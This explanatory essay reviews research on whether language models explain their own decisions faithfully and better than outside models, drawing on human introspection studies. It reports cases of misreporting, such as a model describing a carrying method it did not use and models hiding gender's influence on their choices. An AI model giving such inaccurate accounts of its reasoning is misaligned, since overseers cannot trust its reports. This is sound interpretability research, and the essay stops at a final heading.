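# Does a language model explain its own behaviour better than another model can?

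## What it means for a model, or another model, to explain a decision

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. During training it develops strategies that nobody programmed, spread over billions of calculations, and its developers mostly do not know what those strategies are. The obvious shortcut is to ask the model why it gave an answer, and it will reply with reasons in fluent prose. One can also ask a different model, which had no part in the decision, and see whether its reasons are any worse. Several research groups have run this comparison and disagree about the result. They also set it up differently, which makes their findings harder to compare than they look.

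In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned medical data into short descriptions of patients and asked language models for a verdict. One description is of a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that is not angina, normal blood pressure and cholesterol, and a flat ST segment, which is one stretch of the heart trace. Suppose a model answers that he has heart disease and gives the ST segment as its reason. The model that made the judgement is the *target model* (some papers call it the reference model), and whichever model supplies the reasons is the *explainer*. When the target supplies them, the result is a *self-explanation*. If we show a second model the same description and verdict and ask why the first model decided as it did, its answer, which may well also point to the ST segment, is a *cross-model explanation*.

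Both accounts could pass for a doctor's note, but that is weak evidence that either describes how the model reached its verdict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. If the verdict changes when only the patient's age changes, then age affected the decision, and an explanation that mentions only the ST segment leaves out something that mattered, even if its cardiology is convincing.

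Reading an explanation more carefully does not show whether it matches the model's actual reasoning, because readers can judge only whether it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need one. They also reject scoring explanations against correct answers supplied by people, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do. They worry about a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, accompanied by persuasive reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

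They add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model did, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs. Finding one such input is too easy a test of whether an explanation is unfaithful. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is, and for which model, task and kind of input.

### Three ways to test an explanation

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. The changed input is called a *counterfactual*. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, about a small piece of code that produced whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. One possible explanation was that the names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers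 renamed them "a" and "b", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, the error fell to 1 attempt in 30. This is good evidence that the names misled the model, but it doesn't show what the model did with them.

The target can also propose the change itself. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) describe a model that rejects a candidate for a software job. They ask it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would accept the candidate. The model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then submit the edited résumé in a new session, because in the old one the model might accept it just to be consistent with its own edit. If the model now accepts the candidate, the explanation passes. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different wording of the request might have succeeded.

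A different approach is to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the target's verdicts. The observer, called the *predictor*, can be a person or a model. It sees the heart patient and the target's verdict, then guesses the target's verdict on a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The rise in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped, a property researchers call *simulatability*. This fits what people want explanations for, but an explanation can help for the wrong reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at knowing when to trust the model, even though every highlight would be false. Their example concerns trust rather than prediction, but Mayne and colleagues similarly worry that in their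 own 2026 test, any sensible explanation might help the predictor by adding context, whatever its source.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Activations* are the numbers that a model computes from each input on the way to its output. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these numbers or change them mid-calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which showed that the answer depended on the intermediate step of identifying the state.

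The same research also found a self-explanation that was wrong. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Evidence of an unfaithful explanation doesn't get much clearer than this. But Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that applying it to a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort.

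Each of these tests measures faithfulness only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they rest on different assumptions and may pick up different aspects of faithfulness, so their conclusions can vary. The gap between plausible and faithful explanations should not be exaggerated either. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), which scored written explanations by intervening on activations, reports that the more plausible ones also tended to be more faithful, but warns that the sample was small.

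### Why self-explanations came under suspicion

Much of the early doubt about models' explanations of themselves came from tests with planted cues. The tester runs a prompt with and without a cue that ought not to matter, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If the model's answer changes, the cue mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023. Chen and colleagues used the method in 2025 on models that write a *reasoning trace*, the working a model produces before its final answer. A trace is more text from the same model and can also be unfaithful, even though it can look like a transcript of the model's processing.

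A model can leave an influence out of its explanation even when nobody planted that influence. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between a man of 54 and a woman of 26 for a nursing job. In 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders. If age and skills had been driving the choice, the model should still have preferred the younger candidate, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations referred to traits, skills and age, but never mentioned gender in either version.

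Mayne and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that planted cues have become less useful as a test because newer models are influenced by them less often. But newer models can still give misleading explanations. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.2, a much later OpenAI model, had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

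*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify what would have changed their decisions. One task, on heart disease, used only four facts per patient: age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. That allowed 1,936 combinations, few enough to ask a model about every one and find exactly where its verdict flips. The researchers then asked the model for a change to the patient that would have reversed its verdict. OpenAI's o3 always found one, but it overshot the nearest such change by an average of half the span of the data. A clinician learns little about the model from hearing that a blood pressure of 80 would have changed the verdict if 110 would have been enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, o3's edits became tiny and reversed the verdict only around 40% of the time. Across seven models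 and three tasks, no model identified the smallest change in more than 32% of cases.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Mayne suggests this may be because training pushes models to represent the outside world but does little to make them represent their own decisions. This is a conjecture, and he is unsure whether it holds for the newest training methods.

Results are better when any edit that reverses the model's answer counts as a success. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When a model had to name its key evidence before making the edit, its edits overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important,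 but reversed its answer less often. The explanations had become more plausible and less faithful. Madsen and colleagues had already found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and nothing since has overturned that. The wording of a self-explanation does not reliably show whether it is faithful.

Sarkar (2024) goes further, arguing in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model asked to explain an output just runs again, predicting one word after another to suit the request. He says a real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, the activations or the model's internal settings. If the model cannot access these while it writes, its answer cannot reflect them. He thinks asking for the answer and the reasons together makes no difference. He calls the results "exoplanations" because they are outside what they are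 supposed to explain, and he would keep them only as an aid to the user's own critical thinking.

Sarkar cites studies in which models misdescribe their own outputs, but these failures do not show that the relevant information is always out of reach. The run that writes the explanation uses the same *weights* as the run that made the decision. Weights are the numbers that training sets and that the model uses in every calculation. As Madsen and colleagues observe, the model could therefore in principle access or simulate its earlier decision while explaining it. Sarkar is right that nothing in the procedure guarantees this, and the carried 1 is what his account predicts. Experiments are needed to find out whether it ever happens.

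### What a second model adds

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Mind the Gap* that when a model picks out the words behind its answer, it is guessing from its training data. If so, the target model can guess what a sensible judge would have noticed about the heart patient, because its training text includes plenty about heart disease. But another model of equal ability, with the same public knowledge, should guess just as well. If the target's explanations are reliably better, it is presumably using *privileged access*, which is information about a model's own states or tendencies that the model can use and an outside observer cannot. The difference in score between the two models is the *own-model advantage*.

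Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turn this into a definition. A model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" fails the test, because a model probably got that sentence from its training or its instructions. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might be introspective if the training data contained no corrections of the model's arithmetic, but if it contained many, another model could draw the same conclusion from them. The definition only rules out certain sources for the fact and does not say how the model learns it.

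An own-model advantage therefore differs from a faithful explanation. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model that imitates people well enough, both when it judges and when it explains, could give accurate explanations without consulting itself. Another model that imitates people equally well could explain the same decisions just as accurately, so the first would have no advantage. A model might also explain its own decisions better than any other model can and still describe them badly. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly use "self-explanation" as the name of a task, without suggesting that the model looks inward to perform it.

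*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts its weights. Experimenters use it to teach an outside model how the target model behaves, or to teach the target to report on itself.

Every comparison of this kind involves four choices, and each of them can create an own-model advantage or hide one.

1. What is explained. It may be the reasons for a verdict, as with the heart patient. Binder and colleagues instead ask about a property of an answer the model has not yet given, such as whether it would be an even number. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) concerns a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words.

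2. Who the outsider is. A weak outsider may lose simply because it is weak, which is why Binder and colleagues want a stronger one. A close relative of the target may do well because the two share habits, and Mayne and colleagues take their outside explanations only from other families of models.

3. What the outsider is given. It may see one question and one verdict, or it may have had fine-tuning on thousands of the target's answers. If the target can consult its own reasoning trace and the outsider cannot, the target may win by rereading its notes.

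4. What counts as the truth. For a temperature setting the experimenter knows the answer, having chosen it. For a prediction about behaviour, one runs the target and looks. For the reasons behind a verdict nobody has the answer, and the experimenter must fall back on changed inputs, a predictor's accuracy or measurements of activations, each with the weaknesses already described.

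## Reports of which factors weighed in a decision, by people and by language models

Psychologists compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with outsiders' explanations decades before anyone tried this with language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

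Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain such choices using shared ideas about what usually causes what. A stocking's knit or sheerness sounds like a reason to prefer it, while its place on a table does not. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be right, but he could have reached that answer by thinking about why people generally enjoy parties, then checking that no one he strongly disliked was there. On this theory, people are often right about themselves, but an outsider with the same general ideas should be right just as often.

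### The job applicant

Nisbett and Bellows tested that prediction in an experiment reported in the 1977 paper. They asked women to read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. Four details each appeared in some files and were left out of others: that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also told some participants that they would meet her. Each participant rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then reported how far each factor had raised or lowered each rating. The researchers measured a factor's actual effect by comparing the average ratings of participants given that factor with those of participants who were not.

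A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how much more or less they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. The table shows how closely the participants' reports correlated with the actual effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

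| Judgement | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the observers' guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects, so having made the judgement gave participants no advantage. On the other three judgements both groups did badly, and in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same commonly held theories about what affects such judgements. It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence, but fewer people know that we tend to rate someone more favourably when we expect to meet her.

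They therefore proposed a stricter test, in which a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who has just a general description of the situation. The own-model advantage applies the same standard to language models.

### Replies from other psychologists

The tie between participants and observers is weaker evidence against participants' access to their own thought processes than it looks. Each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objects to inferring a lack of access from the similarity of the two groups. A participant might have noticed exactly why she thought the applicant intelligent, while an observer guessed the same reasons. If participants had done better than observers, however, that would have been evidence of access.

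The averages could also hide accurate reports. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less. If everyone reported her own reaction correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be zero, and the analysis would miss the accuracy of the individual reports. In 1978, Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found what they considered clear evidence of access. Participants who said that a factor had influenced them tended to have higher ratings. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a thesis that reviews the dispute, describes these correlations as small but significant.

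Smith and Miller also complained that nothing could refute the theory, since correct reports count as good guesses and wrong ones as failures of introspection. This seems unfair to the observer comparison, in which participants could have been more accurate than the observers.

Other critics pointed out that each participant had seen only one version of the file. The researchers could detect the effect of the car accident only by comparing groups, so it was perhaps unreasonable to expect a participant to detect it from a single reading. Nisbett and Ross replied that people have the same limitation in ordinary life, because we never meet the same person both with and without the accident.

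The follow-up studies that MacCoun reviews had mixed results. Wright and Rip had teenagers and their parents rank imaginary colleges, and found that people described their own priorities more accurately than their relatives described them. Weiss and Brown had women record their moods every day for two months, and found that outsiders' ideas of what had affected those moods were almost identical to the women's own. Kraut and Lewis found a correlation of .42 between reported and actual influence, but it fell to .15 after they removed the part that observers' expectations could explain, so most of the accuracy in that study was available to an outsider.

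Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a theory of when verbal reports should be accurate. People who think aloud can report what they are attending to in short-term memory, so the timing and wording of a question matter. MacCoun notes that Ericsson and Simon objected to questions such as why someone supposes he took more electric shock than average, which a person can answer without trying to remember anything. This could explain why Nisbett and Wilson's participants fell back on general theories, but it does not show that better questions would have produced better answers. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that people might do better if researchers coached them or interrupted them mid-judgement.

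Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people a better chance of reporting accurately. They told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose. Each participant then made 100 choices, each between two homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported the *weight* they had given each attribute, meaning how much it had counted for or against a home. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as considering only one attribute.

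In the first study, participants' reported weights correlated .80 on average with their estimated weights. The researchers described the task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of .44. None of them predicted a correlation above .80.

This experiment also had observers, who were much better informed than those of Nisbett and Bellows. Each saw all of one participant's choices and received a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. Their average correlation was about .63, still .17 lower than the participants'. When the choice was between films, participants scored .57 and observers about .32.

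So the participants knew something that motivated observers who saw the same choices could not work out. Morris and colleagues think introspection is a plausible source of this knowledge, but there are others, such as memory of a deliberate decision. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, and someone who has decided to judge homes by their kitchens need only remember that decision. Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people know their own intentions better than observers do. Remembering such a decision can't be the whole explanation, because only 15% of the film group relied on one attribute and their lead over observers was larger.

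Participants may also have had theories about themselves. A resident of Manhattan, for example, may already know that he gives up space for location. The researchers found that observers did no better when they resembled the participant demographically. This counts against participants having relied on theories shared by people of similar background, but a person could still have learned from past choices that he has unusual tastes.

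### Giving a model preferences at random

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to test whether a language model could report what influenced its decisions. Earlier work on models predicting their own answers left this open, because a model might silently produce the answer and then report it. The researchers also had to rule out common-sense guesses, so they gave the models randomly drawn preferences.

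They used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each decision had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They then fine-tuned both models on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. Each example contained an instruction to imagine being the character, a description of two options and the choice that the character's weights favoured, but not the weights.

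This example uses three attributes and invented numbers. Each condo's values run from 0, the lowest in the range, to 1, the highest.

| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Walkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macbeth's weight | −60 | 80 | 20 |
| Condo A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Condo B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

To score a condo, we multiply each value by its weight and add the results.

Condo A: (−60 × 0.8) + (80 × 0.2) + (20 × 0.9) = −14

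Condo B: (−60 × 0.2) + (80 × 0.6) + (20 × 0.4) = 44

Macbeth chooses condo B, though many buyers would prefer A, which is larger and in a more walkable area. The model sees only the two descriptions and the choice. It can infer little from this one choice, since a love of high ceilings alone would have produced it. But across 50 choices, the attributes vary in different combinations, and the model can see a pattern.

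The next step is to find out what the model has actually learned. The researchers showed each model 50 new pairs of options per character and recorded its choices. They then used *logistic regression*, a statistical method that finds the weights that best account for a set of choices. In the example, it takes the differences between A and B, which are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5. It multiplies each by an unknown weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and sets the probability of choosing A at 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). It then looks for weights that make the model's recorded choices as probable as possible.[^]

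Suppose this gives weights of −50, 70 and 40 after conversion back to the original scale. The model has mostly learned Macbeth's tastes, but it gives walkability more weight than he does. In separate sessions, we ask it to imagine making such a choice and to report only its weights. It reports −30, 60 and −30. These correlate at .69 with the weights it actually uses, because they are roughly right for the first two attributes and wrong for the third. A common-sense guess of 80, 50 and 70 would score −.89. The same guess might score well for a character who happened to love large homes, but over many random characters the positive and negative scores should cancel out.

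The actual study had 500 weights per model. The weights the models used correlated .84 and .87 with the ones the researchers had tried to instil, so the fine-tuning had largely worked. GPT-4o's reports correlated .54 with the weights it used, and GPT-4o-mini's correlated .50. When the researchers put the same questions to the models before fine-tuning, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense accounts for very little of the result. The models also could not have reread their choices, because they never chose and reported in the same session. Even so, a correlation of .54 means that the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights.

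Further training improved the reports, raising the correlations to .74 and .75. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, this time on the correct weights for 50 of the characters, and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. They compare these correlations with the best result they know of for people, about .80. The comparison is loose because the human figure averages each person's own correlation, while the models' figures pool all the characters.

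The improvement also carried over to preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

### Whether the models learned the weights as facts

The original models are in the position of Nisbett and Bellows's observers. They have information about what people generally want but none about Macbeth's choices. The fine-tuned models' better performance therefore shows that they learned something about Macbeth from the 5,000 choices. An observer like those in the study by Morris and colleagues would also have seen those choices, and might have worked out that Macbeth likes small condos with high ceilings. The choices certainly contained enough information for this,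 since the models saw 50 per character in training and the researchers' own regression used the same number to estimate the weights.

The models cannot have memorised the weights as numbers, because the numbers were not in the training data. But someone who read 50 of Macbeth's decisions would come to believe that he dislikes large homes, even if nobody had said so. Fine-tuning may give a model similar information about Macbeth, which it then uses both to choose as him and to describe him. Its report would be correct, and even faithful, because that information would be driving its choices, but the model would have produced the report without examining how it chose.

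Nisbett and Wilson had seen something similar in stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who could report with at least some accuracy how much weight they gave each factor. Such accuracy was unusual in the research Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. But these experts had been formally trained in how to weigh the evidence, and could have been reciting what they remembered. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking such experts what weights their teachers had recommended, or what weights a colleague would use, and crediting them with self-knowledge only to the extent that their reports of their own weights were more accurate than those answers.

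Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. They suggest that fine-tuning a model to give factors certain weights in its choices might also make it tend to report those weights, even without introspection. The choices and reports would then agree because the same training produced both.

One could test this by fine-tuning a model on the same choices, written as news about somebody else, and then asking it for that person's weights. If it reported the weights as accurately as the models trained to choose as Macbeth, those models' accuracy could be explained without supposing that they had consulted their own decision-making.

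Looking at cases where a model's weights differ from the instilled ones would also help. In the example, the model gives walkability a weight of 40, although Macbeth's choices implied 20. If the model reported a weight closer to 40 than to 20, that would suggest it knew something about itself that was not in the fine-tuning data. But Plunkett and colleagues suspect that such differences come from common-sense preferences left over from before the fine-tuning, which an outsider could guess.

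The test with new characters avoids the problem of learned facts, since the fine-tuning data contained nothing about Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. But common sense could again explain why the model's reports match its choices. Both may come from the same belief about what Valjean would like, and another model might well share that belief.

Some of the gain from training may come from the model understanding the question better. The prompt asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that strongly prefers quiet vacuum cleaners might answer 80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80. Training on examples with negative weights would correct this misunderstanding and raise the score without teaching the model anything about its preferences. It is unclear how much of the improvement this explains.

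Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the same 5,000 choices, but compared each model's reports only with its own choices. A stricter comparison, possible with the study's existing materials, would also score GPT-4o's reports against the weights that GPT-4o-mini uses. If the reports fitted both models' weights equally well, they would contain nothing specific to GPT-4o. It would be hard for either model's reports to fit its own weights better than the other's, because both models ended up so close to the same instilled weights.

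## Comparing a model with its near-copies

A model may describe itself better than another model does only because the two were trained differently. Suppose one model learned mostly from American writing and another mostly from British writing. We ask each whether "The team is winning" or "The team are winning" is better English, and the American model picks "is". It is also more likely to write "is", so its answer matches its own habits better than the British model's answer does. But the answer only reflects American English, and any other model with similar training would have given it too.

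Binder and colleagues found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts about it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that shared fine-tuning data does not make two models alike, because each still has the effects of its earlier training. A fairer comparison would use another model that knows nearly everything the model being tested knows. If the tested model still describes itself better than the other model describes it, differences between the two models are a much less likely explanation.

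### Grammar and word prediction in 21 models

To check a model's reports, Song and colleagues needed a fact about it that they could measure without asking. They used the probability that a model assigns to a sentence, which is how likely the model is to write it. They took pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is", and calculated each model's direct preference:

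direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

Then they asked the model which sentence was better, to be answered with "1" or "2". The prompted preference is the log probability of the answer that picks the first sentence minus that of the answer that picks the second. They averaged it over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any bias toward answering "1". If a model answers from the same information that it uses to write, its direct and prompted preferences should correlate across many pairs.

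The researchers tested 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, without extra training. They focused on 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a pair that every model judges the same way can't be used to test one model's self-knowledge.

In a second experiment, the models had to choose which of two words should come next in a text. For example, after a sentence about Van Gogh declaring his love and proposing, the choice was between "marriage" and "fielder". Half of the 4,000 items came from Wikipedia and recent news. The other half were nonsense sentences and random strings of words. These have no right answer for the models to agree on, so each model's peculiarities can affect its choice more.

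Song and colleagues measured the similarity of two models in two ways. The first was a ranking by how closely the models were related. Versions of a model that differed only in their random seed, which here changed the order of the training data, ranked closest. Next came versions of the same model with and without training to follow instructions, then other members of the family, then unrelated models. The second measure was the correlation between the two models' direct preferences.

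### How similarity can look like self-knowledge

This constructed example uses 20 sentence pairs and three models, A, B and C. B is a near-copy of A, and C comes from another family. We ask A which sentence in each pair is better, then compare its answers with the sentences to which each model assigns the higher probability.

| Model | Pairs on which its probabilities agree with A's probabilities | Pairs on which its probabilities agree with A's answers |
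|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 |
| B | 18 | 16 |
| C | 12 | 12 |

A's answers match its own probabilities on 16 pairs, B's on 16 and C's on 12. A therefore has a raw advantage of 20 percentage points over C, which on its own would suggest that A has self-knowledge, but no advantage over B, which is more similar to A.

Only the two pairs on which A's and B's probabilities differ can distinguish self-knowledge from shared knowledge. In this example, A's answers match its own probabilities on one pair and B's on the other. If they had matched A's on both, the scores would have been 17 for A and 15 for B. That would have been a hint of self-knowledge, though two pairs are far too few to rely on.

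### What the comparison found

The real models behaved much like A. All of them judged grammar better than chance by every measure the researchers used, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. But each model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above .25 in the grammar experiment. The answers correlated slightly better with the model's own probabilities than with those of unrelated models, by about .03, but not significantly better than with those of its near-copies or other members of its family.

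Song and colleagues then used a regression to hold the measured similarity between models constant, and found that models fitted themselves slightly worse than their similarity predicted. The regression assumes a straight-line relationship, so if extra similarity matters less among models that are already very alike, it will overestimate how well a model should fit itself. The result therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that models are especially bad at knowing themselves.

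Comparing the OLMo models does not require this assumption, because some of them differ only in their seed. When the researchers compared only OLMo models, pairing a model with itself changed the correlation by between −.011 and .008, depending on the set of items. None of these differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a large own-model advantage in these tasks, but the questions were a weak test of self-knowledge. Only three of the eight grammar prompts asked which sentence the model itself would produce. The other five asked about English, so a model could answer them as intended from its knowledge of grammar, without considering its own habits. The main analysis averaged over all eight prompts.

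Near-copies also make an advantage harder to detect, because the more alike two models are, the less often knowing about one differs from knowing about the other. The random strings of words should have reduced this problem, and Song and colleagues found no advantage there either, but they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) attributes the failures to some smaller models, although a separate analysis of the largest models in the study, with 70 billion weights or more, also found no sign of introspection.

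### Whether a model can introspect by reading its own output

Under the near-copy test, a model must outdo an outsider to count as introspective. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding "lightweight" definition. A self-report is introspective if it "accurately describes an internal state (or mechanism)" of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report, even though an outsider might be able to report the same thing just as well. Comșa and Shanahan draw on theories that people understand themselves in much the same way as they understand others.

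Even this definition excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way of doing. They conclude that the description imitated how human writers talk about their work and had no connection to what had happened inside the model.

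They do accept a report about temperature. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the system then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, adjusts the probabilities before the pick. It raises each one to the power 1/*T*, and the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model has written "Elephants are" and is choosing between three words. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

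| Temperature | "large" | "grey" | "musical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

A higher temperature makes the text less predictable. The model has no direct access to the setting, but it may be able to estimate it from the words it has already written.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and correctly answered low. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered high. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the answer through the sentence. They were illustrating a concept and did not measure how often the model was right.

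*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* is a reply by Song, Mahowald and Hu, joined by Harvey Lederman. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and correctly reports a fever, a causal chain connects the fever to his report, so the lightweight definition would count this as introspection, even though anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

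They define introspection in AI as any process that yields information about the system's internal states and is "more reliable than any process with equal or lower computational cost" that a third party could use without special knowledge of the situation. The process can make mistakes, as long as a third party using no more calculation would make more. Computational cost means the amount of calculation, so running the same calculation on less efficient hardware does not raise it. They use this stricter standard because the practical value of introspection is that it could make an external evaluator unnecessary. A report doesn't do that if an evaluator could produce it with no more calculation.

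Gemini's answer about its sentence on the hordes meets the lightweight definition, because the answer was correct and Gemini's temperature setting had helped to cause it. It fails the stricter definition, because another model could read the same sentence and reach the same answer with no more computation. The answer would meet both definitions if Gemini could detect the setting directly, while an outsider could find it only through a computationally heavy analysis of Gemini's internals.

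Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could write and assess its sample text in a hidden reasoning trace, so that the user would see only a correct report. The report would still fail the stricter definition, because an outsider could also ask the model for a sentence and judge it.

### The temperature experiments

Song and her co-authors also tested whether models' reports of their own temperature were reliable. They asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Every model almost always called its temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The models were judging the sentence's style, which depended more on the request than on the temperature.

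In a second study, the researchers kept only the sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared the writer's own judgement with judgements from other models and from the writer itself in a new session, all of which received only the sentence and a description of the request. The writer's own judgement was no more accurate than those of other models.

However, neither did better than random guessing, so the tie is weak evidence about which has better access. The chance-level scores do undermine the lightweight reading, which also requires the report to be accurate. Temperature was unlikely to reveal privileged access anyway, because it acts on the model's probabilities after the model has computed them. The case helps separate the two definitions, but we can learn little from it about whether models can report states that do take part in their calculations.

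The stricter definition is also hard to apply. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) stress in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it requires an advantage over any process that takes as little computation, even one that doesn't use another language model. They re-examined a study in which Llama-3.1-8B learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from its own activations. A simple classifier that used only the words of the input predicted the labels at least as well.

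A model therefore fails the test if a near-copy explains the model's behaviour equally well with the same amount of compute, provided that a third party could use the copy. A model that beats the copy may still fail, because some other method that takes little compute might do better than the copy.

Macbeth's condo preferences are a harder case. Singh and colleagues note that an outsider could estimate the weights in the study by Plunkett and colleagues by watching the model choose. They conclude that the model's access is privileged only compared with an observer who cannot collect such choices. But an outsider would need many choices, while the model gave its report in a single answer. With only the resources used for that answer, an outsider might see just one choice and learn very little. Whether the model's access counts as privileged then depends on how we measure those resources, and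 on whether having read the fine-tuning data would count as special knowledge.

### Whether a model knows when it is right

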